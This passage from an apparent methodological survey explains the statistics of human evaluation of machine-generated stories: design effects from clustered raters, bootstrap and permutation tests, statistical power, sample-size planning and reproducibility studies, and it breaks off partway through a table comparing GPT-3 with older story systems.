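One rater for each of 300 stories gives a more precise score than ten raters for each of 100, and requires 300 answers instead of 1,000. But with only one rater per story, the researcher can't measure agreement between raters.

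The design effect varies a lot between studies. Meena's agreement coefficient of 0.42 for replies that make sense, with five workers per reply, implies a design effect of about 2.7. Re3's kappa of 0.06 for humanness implies a design effect of only about 1.1, so its score of 83.3% has an interval of roughly 79% to 88%. This narrow interval does not show that the ratings are good, because workers who click at random have a ρ of about 0 and can produce a narrower interval than careful workers who respond to real differences between the stories.

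### Workers who answer many questions

Answers from the same worker also resemble each other, because some people say yes more readily than others. The usual model, as in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, treats each answer as the sum of an overall average, an item effect, a worker effect and random error.

Let ρ_w be the correlation between two answers that the same worker gives about different stories. A value of 0.1 would mean that workers' personal rates of saying yes have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so many would lie between 67% and 93%. The design effect then has a third term:

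1 + (*K* − 1)ρ + (*m* − 1)ρ_w

Here *m* is the average workload, taken over answers rather than workers. Suppose five workers give 40 answers each and another 50 workers give two each. The average worker gives about 5 answers. But 200 of the 300 answers come from someone who gave 40, so *m* is (200 × 40 + 100 × 2) ÷ 300, or 27.3.

The same 240 yes answers then have very different intervals, depending on who gave them:

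| Workers | Design effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, 3 stories each | 1.8 | 73.9–86.1% |
| 5 workers with 40 stories, 50 with 2 | 4.2 | 70.7–89.3% |
| 3 workers, all 100 stories each | 11.5 | 64.7–95.3% |

The middle row resembles what Karpinska and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, where a handful of workers rated more than half of the stories. The last row has three raters, the most common number in Mei and colleagues' survey. Its interval is only a rough guide, because three people are too few to show how much raters in general differ. Such a study can support a conclusion about how these three people judged the system, but hardly one about readers in general.

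### Resampling stories and workers

Real studies are often too irregular for these formulas. The bootstrap instead draws new datasets at random from the real one, calculates the score for each, and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty.

The simplest bootstrap draws 300 answers from the original 300, but this treats them as independent and gives about the same interval as the textbook formula. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), the procedure draws stories and workers separately instead. For the invented study with 55 workers it goes like this:

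1. Draw 100 stories at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some stories will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 55 workers from the 55 in the same way.
3. Count each original answer as many times as its story came up multiplied by the number of times its worker came up. If the story came up three times and the worker twice, the answer counts six times. If either did not come up, it doesn't count.
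4. Calculate the percentage of yes answers.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 10,000 times and sort the percentages. The interval runs from the value 2.5% of the way up the list to the value 97.5% of the way up.

The method requires a record of which worker gave each answer. The multiplication rule in step 3 follows the worked example in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018).

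This bootstrap isn't exact. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when every answer depends on both an item and a rater. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes this bootstrap as mildly conservative even when the data are very unbalanced, meaning that its intervals are somewhat too wide.

The variance estimate is only mildly too large for large datasets, but the excess matters more in a small story evaluation. In step 3, an answer's weight is the product of two random counts, which varies more than a single count. This makes the estimate too large by about twice the variance of independent answers. The design effect of 4.2 in the table above becomes about 6.2, and the interval widens from 70.7–89.3% to about 68.7–91.3%. With 100 workers who judge three stories each, the design effect rises from 1.8 to 3.8, and the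 interval is nearly 50% wider than it should be.

The researcher should therefore match the resampling to the study. If no worker judged more than a few stories, resampling whole stories with all their answers is enough, and gives an interval of about 74.3% to 85.7%. If a few people supplied most of the answers, it makes sense to resample workers as well. When the same group of workers judges the same batch of stories, Pandita and colleagues resample batches first, then stories and workers within each batch.

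The bootstrap also fails when every answer is yes, because every simulated dataset then scores 100% and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true score too rarely in small samples. For grouped data, adjusting the standard error did not fully correct the coverage in small samples either. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

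### What the interval means

The 95% describes the method and not the particular interval. If many researchers ran the same study and each calculated an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. A single interval either contains it or doesn't. People often read "75.1% to 84.1%" as a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true score, but that is the definition of a different thing, a Bayesian credible interval. It requires an assumption about which scores were plausible before the study. If every score from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the credible interval for 240 yes answers out of 300 is also 75.1% to 84.1%, so the misreading does little harm in this case. (Both figures ignore clustering.)

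About 83% of repeat studies should have a score inside the first study's 95% interval. Expecting 95% is another mistake, because chance affects the repeat's score as well as the original's.

The interval also depends on how the score is calculated. In the invented study, 86 of the 100 stories got a majority of yes votes. Wilson's interval for this score is 77.9% to 91.5%, which is wider because each story now counts as one answer instead of several.

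All these intervals allow for chance in which stories and workers ended up in the study, but not for choices that were the same throughout it, such as the source of the prompts. If the prompts are a random sample from a writing forum, the interval applies to stories written for that forum's prompts. If a language model wrote them, as in the Re3 study, the interval doesn't show how the system would handle prompts written by people. If the researcher generated five stories from each of 20 prompts, the stories for one prompt will resemble one another, so the prompt is the group to resample.

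Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different story each time. When each prompt gets one story, the confidence interval accounts for this variation because it contributes to the differences between stories. The interval does not account for changes to the settings that control the randomness, or for a researcher generating several drafts and keeping the best. If a researcher does select drafts this way, the score reflects both the system and the selection.

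A study that runs on a single day also can't measure how much scores change from day to day, as they did in Karpinska and colleagues' three-day experiment. Suppose the true score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combined with the standard error of 2.9 points, this variation widens the margin from 5.7 to 8.2 points, which makes the interval 71.8% to 88.2%.

The wording of the question can bias the score in one direction throughout a study. If 20% of answers are an automatic yes, an observed score of 80% means that careful readers approved only 75%. The interval of 74.3% to 85.7% just includes 75%. A study with 1,000 stories would have an interval of 78.2% to 81.8%, which excludes 75%, because a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the bias.

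## Comparing two systems: tests and sample size

In the invented study, 240 of 300 answers to "Is this story consistent?" were yes, so the system, here called A, had an approval score of 80%. Suppose system B writes stories for the same 100 prompts, three new workers judge each story, and 219 of the 300 answers are yes, or 73%. A may really write more consistent stories, or the difference may be due to chance variation in the stories and workers.

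A significance test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of seven points or more, in either direction, if the two systems had the same true score. Researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

### Testing two percentages

The simplest test divides the gap by its standard error. If all 600 answers are independent, the variances of the two scores add up:

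√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 300 + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 300) = 0.0345, or 3.45 points

The gap is therefore 7 ÷ 3.45 = 2.03 standard errors, which is called the z statistic. Chance alone produces a z at least this far from zero about 4% of the time, so p is 0.04 and the gap is significant.

But three answers about the same story are not independent, and A's design effect was 1.6. Suppose that 52 of B's stories got three yes answers, 22 got two, 19 got one and 7 got none. B's design effect is then also about 1.6. Accounting for this clustering multiplies the standard error by √1.6, to 4.36 points, so z falls to 1.60, p rises to 0.11, and the gap is no longer significant.

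The correction is larger if a few workers gave most of the answers. With five busy workers and 50 occasional ones, the design effect would be 4.2 and p would be 0.32. If three people judged all of A's stories and three others judged all of B's, the design effect would be 11.5 and p would be 0.55.

A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the systems are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to 15.6 points, so A could be much better than B or slightly worse. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) warns against treating inconclusive human evaluations as evidence that two models are equal, because many such studies had too few judgments. To show that two systems are within five points of each other, a researcher needs a confidence interval entirely between −5 and 5 points.

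Checking whether the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, as some readers do instead of running a test, is too strict. If the answers were independent, A's Wilson interval would be 75.1% to 84.1% and B's would be 67.7% to 77.7%. These intervals overlap, even though the test gives a p-value of 0.04.

### Stories for the same prompts

The test above suits a study in which each system has its own prompts. If both systems write for the same prompts, researchers can compare the two stories for each prompt. A prompt that is hard for every system then lowers both scores and doesn't affect the comparison.

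McNemar's test does this for studies with one verdict per story, such as a majority vote. In the invented study, 86 of A's stories got a majority of yes votes, and so did 74 of B's. Suppose they fall like this:

| | B's story: yes | B's story: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A's story: yes** | 64 | 22 |
| **A's story: no** | 10 | 4 |

The 68 prompts on which both stories got the same verdict don't show which system is better, so the test ignores them. On the other 32, A won 22 times and B won 10 times. If the systems were equally good, each of these prompts would be like a coin toss. The simple version of the test calculates

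(22 − 10)² ÷ (22 + 10) = 4.5

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.034. The exact version works out how often 32 coin tosses split 22–10 or more unevenly, and gives 0.0501. One result is significant and the other narrowly misses.

The exact test tends to give p-values that are too high because the number of wins has to be a whole number, which also makes the exact confidence interval too wide. A compromise called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, and gives 0.035. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared these versions in 2013 and preferred the simple and mid-p tests to the exact one. Researchers should choose a version before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever gives the result they want.

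In this example, comparing the stories prompt by prompt gives the same p-value, 0.034, as an ordinary test of 86% against 74%. The pairing doesn't help because the verdicts on A's and B's stories appear unrelated. Unrelated verdicts would both be yes on 86% × 74% = 63.6% of prompts, and the table has 64. If some prompts were hard for both systems, both stories might instead pass on 72 prompts, only A's on 14, only B's on 2 and neither on 12. The two scores would still be 86% and 74%, but p would be 0.003 by the simple formula and 0.004 by the exact one.

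McNemar's test treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote. A permutation test over prompts keeps that information:

1. For each prompt, subtract the percentage of yes answers for B's story from the percentage for A's. The average of these differences is 7 points.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, swap the two stories, which reverses the sign of the difference.
3. Calculate the new average.
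4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of averages that are at least 7 points away from zero.

The test always swaps the three answers about a story together, so it needs no separate design-effect correction. In the invented study, p would be about 0.11 if the scores of the two stories for a prompt were uncorrelated, 0.06 if their correlation was 0.3, and 0.02 if it was 0.5. The paired t-test in the Re3 study uses the same kind of differences but calculates p with a formula instead of random swaps.

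Swapping also works for measures that are not averages over items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) uses it to compare translation systems by BLEU, an automatic score computed over a whole set of translations at once.

### The same raters on many stories

A permutation test over prompts assumes that the answers about one prompt are unrelated to those about another. This assumption fails if a few raters judge most of the stories. When each rater judges stories from both systems, differences in strictness mostly cancel out, because a strict rater marks down both, but differences in taste do not. If one of three raters dislikes the way system B ends its stories, that person may reject dozens of them, and a different three raters might have favoured B.

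Researchers can use a regression model that accounts for differences between raters, such as the one Card and colleagues describe for ratings on a scale. It predicts each rating from an overall average, the difference between the systems, how good the texts for that item tend to be, and how generous the rater is. Two more terms let the difference between the systems vary by item and by rater. The model treats items and raters as random draws from larger populations, so its conclusion applies to other prompts and people.

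For yes/no answers, the logistic version of the model predicts the odds of a yes. If system A scores 80% and system B scores 73%, their odds are 4 to 1 and 2.7 to 1, so A's odds are about 1.5 times B's. Three raters are too few for the model to estimate how much raters differ. Software also sometimes fails to fit the model because it is complicated, which is partly why Card and colleagues left out some correlations between its terms.

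Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between a good model and a worse one with 30% of its answers changed (May 2026). They also tested how much it matters to keep track of the raters, by drawing simulated datasets from real ratings in two ways. One method drew one group of raters and used it for every conversation. The other drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one.

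Accuracy here is the share of chatbot conversations on which the model's most common answer matched the human one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 with the same people throughout and 0.019 with separate draws. When the researchers changed only 20% of the answers, 25,000 ratings appeared to be enough for a significant result with separate draws, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same people throughout.

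A similar comparison used social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. Sampling whole batches, and raters within each batch, raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Part of this increase comes from the comments, which also differ from batch to batch. Crowd workers often judge stories in batches too, so an analysis of those judgments should allow for variation in both raters and stories.

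### Several questions and several systems

If two systems are equally good, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference between them. With four independent tests, one for each question, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 12 tests, such as four questions for each of three rival systems, it is 46%. Answers to different questions about the same story are usually correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat.

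The simplest correction for running several tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, a p-value must be below 0.0125. Holm's method detects every difference that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false finding to 5%.

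The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among all the significant ones to 5%. It finds the largest p-value that is below its own rank × 0.05 ÷ 4, and accepts that result and every one with a smaller p-value. The three methods can disagree about the same results:

| Question | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.004 | significant | significant | significant |
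| Grammatical | 0.015 | no | significant | significant |
| Typical | 0.030 | no | no | significant |
| Written by a human | 0.200 | no | no | no |

Holm's method makes sense when a single false finding would do serious harm, for example if researchers will announce that their system is better whenever any question favours it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of many qualities, where one false finding alongside 20 correct ones does little harm. If researchers name one main question in advance, that question needs no correction.

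Researchers can also run too many tests without noticing. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) compared three topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of documents and describe each as a list of words. For each pair of models, they tested at the 5% level whether the first was better and also whether the second was better. Together, the two tests have a 10% chance of producing a false winner when the models are equally good. Three pairs, two document collections and two tasks make 12 comparisons, so about one false winner would be expected if all the models were equally good.

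The same problem arises when researchers analyse one dataset in several ways. Analyses of the invented study have produced p-values of 0.04, 0.11, 0.034 and 0.0501, and reporting only the smallest would raise the chance of a false finding well above 5%. Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan before collecting any answers.

### Studies that are too small

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. If A's true score is seven points higher than B's, a study with 100 stories per system, three raters per story and a standard error of 4.36 points has only about 36% power. Nearly two out of three such studies would find no significant difference.

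Studies that find a significant gap overestimate it. An observed gap must be at least 8.5 points to be significant, so no study with a significant result could report the true gap of seven points, and the average significant gap in A's favour would be about 11.5 points. Statisticians call this a type M error, for magnitude. If the true gap were two points, the power would be 7%, and about one in ten significant results would favour the wrong system. This is a type S error, for sign.

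Card and colleagues examined papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, and found 97 experiments in which people compared systems. Only 24% reported a significance test, although 63% marked the best results in bold or with a star. Among the 51 that used rating scales, 69% of those comparing a new system with an older one had 100 items or fewer, and 57% had three ratings per item.

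To find out what such studies could detect, the researchers used several large sets of ratings, including those from Hashimoto and colleagues' work on typicality, to estimate how much items and raters vary. They then simulated studies with that much variation. Under the larger of their two estimates, which was typical of most of the datasets, a study with three workers and 100 items usually had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even under the smaller estimate, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more workers per item.

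These simulations were for rating scales. Yes/no studies with the same number of answers probably have even less power, because each yes/no answer is noisier. At an approval score of 80%, its standard deviation is 0.40, compared with about 0.32 for a rating under the larger estimate.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found much the same for summaries of news articles, using yes/no questions. They split each human-written reference summary into short facts, such as "David Ospina plays for Arsenal", and three Mechanical Turk workers decided whether a system's summary contained each fact. The researchers collected these judgments for 12 systems and 500 articles, then calculated how often smaller samples would show a significant difference between two systems.

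For systems one or two points apart, the power was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with all 500. With the usual 50 to 100 articles, it reached 80% only for gaps of more than five points. These figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues used ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, as a stand-in for the true difference between systems. The workers agreed with one another far more than in most story evaluations (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75), so the low power must have come mainly from systems doing better on some articles than on others. Only more articles can average out that variation.

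Liu and colleagues also looked at 55 summarization papers from 2022. Of the 39 with a human evaluation, 27 reported a significance test, a much larger share than Card and colleagues found for 2019. None reported a power analysis, and Mei and colleagues found none in their more recent survey either.

### Planning a study

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that 80% of studies land above that line. For scores of 80% and 73%, the number of independent answers per system is

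2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.27) ÷ 0.07² = 571

With three raters per story and a design effect of 1.6, this becomes 571 × 1.6 = 914 answers, or about 305 stories per system. That is three times the size of the invented study. Other numbers of raters, with the same correlation of 0.3 between two answers about a story, would require:

| Raters per story | Stories per system | Answers per system |
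|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 571 |
| 3 | 305 | 915 |
| 5 | 252 | 1,260 |
| 10 | 212 | 2,120 |

Even with an unlimited number of raters, the study would need about 171 stories per system. It would need fewer stories if both systems wrote for the same prompts. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between the scores of the two stories written for each prompt would reduce the number needed from 305 per system to about 215.

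The required sample size grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting a difference between 80% and 76.5%, half the gap, takes about 2,175 independent answers per system, or 1,160 stories with three raters each. A Bonferroni correction for four questions adds about 42% to any of these figures.

When raters choose the better of two texts, the calculation is simpler. If a share *p* of raters prefers system A, Lee gives the number of judgments needed for 90% power as 2.63 ÷ (*p* − 0.5)². If 56% prefer A, that is 731 judgments. For 80% power, 1.96 replaces 2.63, and the number falls to about 545. These are minimums, because Lee leaves out ties and assumes that the judgments are independent.

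Lee also applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes, 26 votes would have been enough to detect the typical preference. But in the closest tenth of these pairs, the winner got 58% of the votes or less, and detecting a preference of 58% takes about 400 votes. Close comparisons are common when researchers test a small improvement to an existing system.

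The hard part is deciding what gap to plan for. Lee suggests a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments, and the example of 731 comes from a pilot of 50. But a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points on each side, so a result of 56% is compatible with no preference at all and with a true preference of 70%, which takes only 66 judgments to detect. Gaps from earlier small studies are also unreliable, because the published ones are often exaggerated. It is better to plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice and to check how the power changes if the true gap is larger or smaller. A pilot is more useful for estimating how closely raters agree.

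Simulation works for designs that are too complicated for a formula. Card and colleagues recommend it for nearly any kind of study. For an approval score, it could go like this:

1. Choose the true scores to plan for, such as 80% and 73%, and the number of stories and raters.
2. Give each simulated story its own chance of a yes, with an average equal to the system's true score. The more these chances vary, the higher the correlation between answers about the same story. For a correlation of 0.3 and a score of 80%, one can draw them from a beta distribution with parameters 1.87 and 0.47.
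3. Draw the raters' answers, adding differences in strictness if the same people will judge many stories.
4. Run the planned significance test on the simulated answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The power is the share of runs in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

Hoyle and colleagues aimed for 90% power in their study of topic models, and their simulations called for at least 15 workers per topic, compared with eight in earlier studies. One task resembled a yes/no question because workers had to spot the word that did not belong in a list and were either right or wrong. The researchers analysed these answers with a test of two proportions, which treats all 15 answers about a topic as independent. If the answers were as strongly correlated as in the invented study, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, and the real power would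 be well below 90%.

### More items or more raters

Researchers with money for a fixed number of answers have to decide how many stories to use and how many raters to assign to each. Extra answers about a story partly repeat the first one, which raises the design effect, so an approval score is most precise with one rater per story.

Two studies from 2026 support this with real data. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* used recorded conversations that several people had labelled for emotion, and the aim was to predict how a whole panel would label them. At all 15 label budgets tested, spreading the labels over more conversations worked better than concentrating them on a few, and the advantage was significant at 14. A second label for the same conversation improved the predictions for that conversation, but a third improved them much less.

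*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) covers evaluations in which a language model gives the answers. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score. Asking the model about each item three times, instead of asking about three times as many items, gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best design. This is about what we would expect if the repeats added nothing, because using a third of the items makes the standard error √3, or about 1.7, times as large. The increase in error should be smaller with human raters, because answers from three people differ more than repeated answers from one model.

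Two other papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings of offensive and toxic comments and found that a fixed budget was often better spent on fewer comments with up to 100 raters each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, concluded from simulations with five datasets that adding raters is often more effective than adding items.

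These researchers instead compared two models that predict human judgments, scoring each by how closely its answers matched the human ones on each item. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a comment is toxic. Model A says yes half the time, like the humans, and model B says yes 60% of the time. With one human answer and one model answer per comment, both models disagree with the human half the time (for B, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5), so no number of comments like this one would show that A is better. With 100 human answers and 100 from each model per comment, the average distance between the human and model percentages would be about 6 points for A and 10 for B.

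Distances behave this way because random error always makes them larger, so it doesn't cancel out over many items. An approval score is an average, in which a chance yes on one story offsets a chance no on another, so it needs only one rater per story. Homan and colleagues mention that their method can be adapted to generated texts by dropping the human reference answers and comparing the ratings each system's texts receive, as a comparison of two approval scores does.

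The results in *Forest vs Tree* follow the same pattern. They show how many raters per item gave the clearest result at the smallest budget that was enough for significance:

| Measure | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|
| Share of items where the model's most common answer matches the humans' | 1 or 2 in four datasets, 100 in the fifth |
| Average distance between the model's and the humans' distribution of answers | 40 to 240 in all five |
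| Share of items on which one model is closer to the humans than the other | 1 in two datasets, 20 to 80 in three |

For the last of these measures, Homan and colleagues found that adding items helped more than adding raters. They explained that if one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, small changes in the errors will seldom change the winner, so extra raters add little. The evidence for this measure is therefore mixed.

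The results favouring the largest panels also depend on how the simulations worked. With 80 raters per item, a budget of 500 answers covers only six items, and in one dataset the best design was 240 raters for a single tweet. So few items can be enough only because the simulation made one model worse on every item. Real systems differ less consistently. In the invented study, A's story beat B's on 22 prompts and lost on 10, so a study with six prompts could easily favour B. The confidence intervals for the same distance measure were also narrowest with one to eight raters per item, so even in these simulations the advantage of a large panel depended on the kind of analysis.

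Card and colleagues also recommend more workers per item, and their subject was ordinary ratings of generated text. But in their simulations every worker rated every item, so the number of workers per item was also the total number of workers. Their larger estimate of variation shows which of the two matters. It implies that the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power, on a scale from 0 to 1, is roughly:

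| Items | Workers | Ratings per item, for each system | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, who rate everything | 3 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3, who rate everything | 3 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10, who rate everything | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 300, who rate one item each | 3 | 0.07 |

Collecting ratings on ten times as many items hardly helps if the same three people rate them all, because those three may prefer one system. Replacing them with 300 people helps more than any other change in the table, even though the number of ratings stays the same. The advice to use "more raters" is therefore good if it means recruiting more people, but usually poor if it means collecting more answers about each story.

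The best design for an approval score therefore has many stories, many workers and few answers from each worker. But workers need some practice to settle on a standard, so a limit of perhaps 10 stories per worker is a reasonable compromise.

Collecting more than one answer for some stories is still useful. If three workers judge a random fifth of the stories, researchers can measure agreement and estimate ρ for their next study. Extra raters also help when stories are scarce. A system can easily write another 200 stories, but a researcher with only 100 human-written reference texts can make the score for those texts more precise only by adding raters.

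## What an approval score shows about text quality

Suppose a careful study finds that 80% of the answers to "Is this story consistent?" are yes. To conclude from this that the system writes good stories, a researcher needs five premises:

1. A second study would give about the same score.
2. Raters answered the question on the form, and not a vaguer one such as "Did I like this?"
3. The properties on the form add up to quality.
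4. The score separates systems that differ.
5. Judging each text on its own is enough.

Each of these can fail. A failure usually rules out some uses of the score and leaves others intact.

### Repeating the study

An agreement coefficient compares raters within one study, who all saw the same form on the same platform. Only a second study can show whether the score is stable, and researchers seldom run one. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how hard it was even to find evaluations they could repeat. They searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 in a leading language-processing conference and its companion journal. They left out evaluations that would cost more than $2,000 to repeat or that needed specialists such as doctors, and emailed the researchers behind the rest.

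| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Reported a suitable evaluation | 116 |
| Researcher answered the email | 45 |
| Researcher could supply the details | 20 |
| All details clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

Without emailing the researchers, Belz and colleagues could have repeated fewer than 5% of the 116 evaluations. In 59 of the papers, they could not tell how many people had taken part. When researchers answered but could not help, it was usually because they had left the job, often a graduate student position, and the files were gone.

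Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them. Their paper, *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, went on to report flaws in every experiment they had selected. These included code that loaded the wrong system's texts, ad hoc exclusion of participants or answers, and mistakes in the published numbers. A confidence interval doesn't account for such flaws, so if raters judged the wrong system's texts, the interval applies to that system instead of the intended one.

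Some evaluations have been repeated, and Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) collected the results in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*. They measured the difference between the original and the repeat with a coefficient of variation, adjusted for small samples. For two scores, this is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average.

| What raters judged | Possible answers | Difference |
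|---|---|---|
| Which of two stances a text takes | two | 6% |
| Simplicity | −2 to 2 | 9% |
| Clarity and fluency (four questions) | 1 to 7 | 12–18% |
| Grammar and content (four questions) | 1 to 5 | 15–34% |
| Grammar and preservation of meaning | 1 to 5, then 1 to 10 in the repeat | 25–26% |
| Strength of preference between two texts | −3 to 3 | 72% |

The simplest question, which had two possible answers, gave the most repeatable results. A difference of 6% at a score of around 80% would be about five percentage points. This is encouraging for yes/no questions, but the question was about a text's stance, which is a matter of fact, and 20 people judged each text. "Is this story enjoyable?" might not repeat as well with three raters.

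The rankings of systems were less stable. No repeat reproduced the original order on every criterion, and one reversed it on both of its criteria. The correlation between that repeat's scores and the original scores was exactly −1, which suggests that there were only two systems.

Small studies can rank systems differently by chance, though. Suppose two systems' true scores are two points apart, and each study uses 100 stories per system and three raters per story, as in the invented study, where the gap had a standard error of 4.36 points. Each study will rank the better system first about 68% of the time, so two studies will disagree about the order 44% of the time even if nobody makes a mistake. If the true gap is seven points, they will disagree 10% of the time.

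Newer repeat studies have had mixed results. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank three explanations of a fact-checking verdict by how well they covered the relevant information. Each of the 40 sets had one reference explanation and two from models. The results differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same main conclusions. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), researchers repeated an evaluation of fluency, then varied it by using a broader range of participants, the same participants at different times, and another definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study collected too few ratings to compare the systems meaningfully, and that its wording may have been quite ambiguous.

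One remedy is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form that Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz published in 2022. Researchers use it to record the number of texts and raters, the possible answers, and how they collected those answers. It also classifies each criterion in three ways:

- It can concern correctness, goodness, or some other feature of the text.
- It can concern the text's form, its content, or both.
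- Raters can judge the text in its own right, against the input, or against something external.

"Is this text grammatical?" is about whether the grammatical form is correct, judged on the text alone. "Is it consistent with the prompt?" is about whether the content is correct, judged against the input. "Did a human write this?" is about a feature of the whole text, judged against an external standard. A record of these distinctions would show when two papers use "coherence" for different things, but it wouldn't show that a script had loaded the wrong file, because the researchers would fill it in believing the file was the right one.

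Belz and colleagues changed their plan in response to what they had found. They now correct and standardise an old experiment, then repeat it twice and compare the two new studies with each other.

Approval scores are most trustworthy when compared within one study, where both systems have the same raters, form and day. Comparing 80% from one paper with 75% from another gives much weaker evidence of which system is better, as the large differences between Karpinska and colleagues' three days of ratings also suggest. A published score is more useful if the texts, the form and the individual answers are public, because other researchers can then check it.

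### Answering the question or giving a general impression

Raters may answer every question with the same overall impression, as Peng and colleagues' participants may have done. The best data for checking this is HANNA, a collection of 1,056 rated stories from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022). Ten systems and one human writer each supplied a story for 96 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

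The form described each point on each scale. A 2 for coherence, for example, meant that most of the story did not make sense. The researchers instructed workers to lower only the relevance score when a story ignored its prompt. They evidently expected some workers to give such a story a 1 on every scale, because they warned that they would reject the work of anyone who did.

They then measured how closely each pair of criteria agreed, using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of story pairs placed in the same order under both criteria, minus the share placed in opposite orders. The correlations ranged from 0.16 for relevance and surprise to 0.62 for coherence and engagement, with an average of 0.41. Ignoring ties, coherence and engagement put two stories in the same order about 81% of the time, and relevance and surprise about 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

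Chhun and colleagues concluded that the six criteria measure distinct aspects of a story. Relevance probably is distinct, since an excellent story can have nothing to do with its prompt. But two other effects distort these numbers in opposite directions.

Noise in the ratings lowers correlations. Workers disagreed a lot, for example giving one human-written story 5, 2 and 4 for coherence and 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. The reliability of the three-worker average, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.29 for coherence and 0.46 for engagement. With ratings this noisy, two criteria could be nearly the same thing and still correlate only modestly.

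The second effect raises correlations. If the errors in two ratings are unrelated, the highest correlation the ratings can have is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For coherence and engagement, that is √(0.29 × 0.46), or 0.37. Even with the upper ends of the two confidence intervals, 0.48 and 0.55, the limit is only 0.51. The observed correlation was 0.62, so the errors must have been related, most likely because the same people gave both ratings. Three workers supplied more than 78% of the ratings, so their habits had a large influence.

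Researchers could avoid the second effect by having different people answer different questions about a story, so that one person's general impression couldn't affect two scores. This would require more people to read each story.

However, raters can tell when a text is readable but dull. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with several older systems that researchers had designed or trained for story writing. Workers gave the older systems' five-sentence stories between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5 for fluency, but only 2.4 to 2.6 for interest.

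In HANNA, the correlations between criteria were higher when Chhun and colleagues compared the average scores of whole systems, since a system that did well on one criterion tended to do well on the others. A system's reported wins on coherence, engagement, empathy and complexity are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent wins. They support the claim that raters liked the system's stories better. To show that the system improves coherence in particular, a paper needs a gap in coherence that stands out from the others, or separate raters for each question.

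### Do the properties add up to quality?

Even if raters judge each property accurately, somebody has to decide how much each one matters. Xie and colleagues' results for news stories show how much can depend on this. GPT-3 and the other systems wrote stories from CNN headlines, and workers rated them alongside CNN's own stories:

| | Fluency | Coherence | Relatedness | Logic | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
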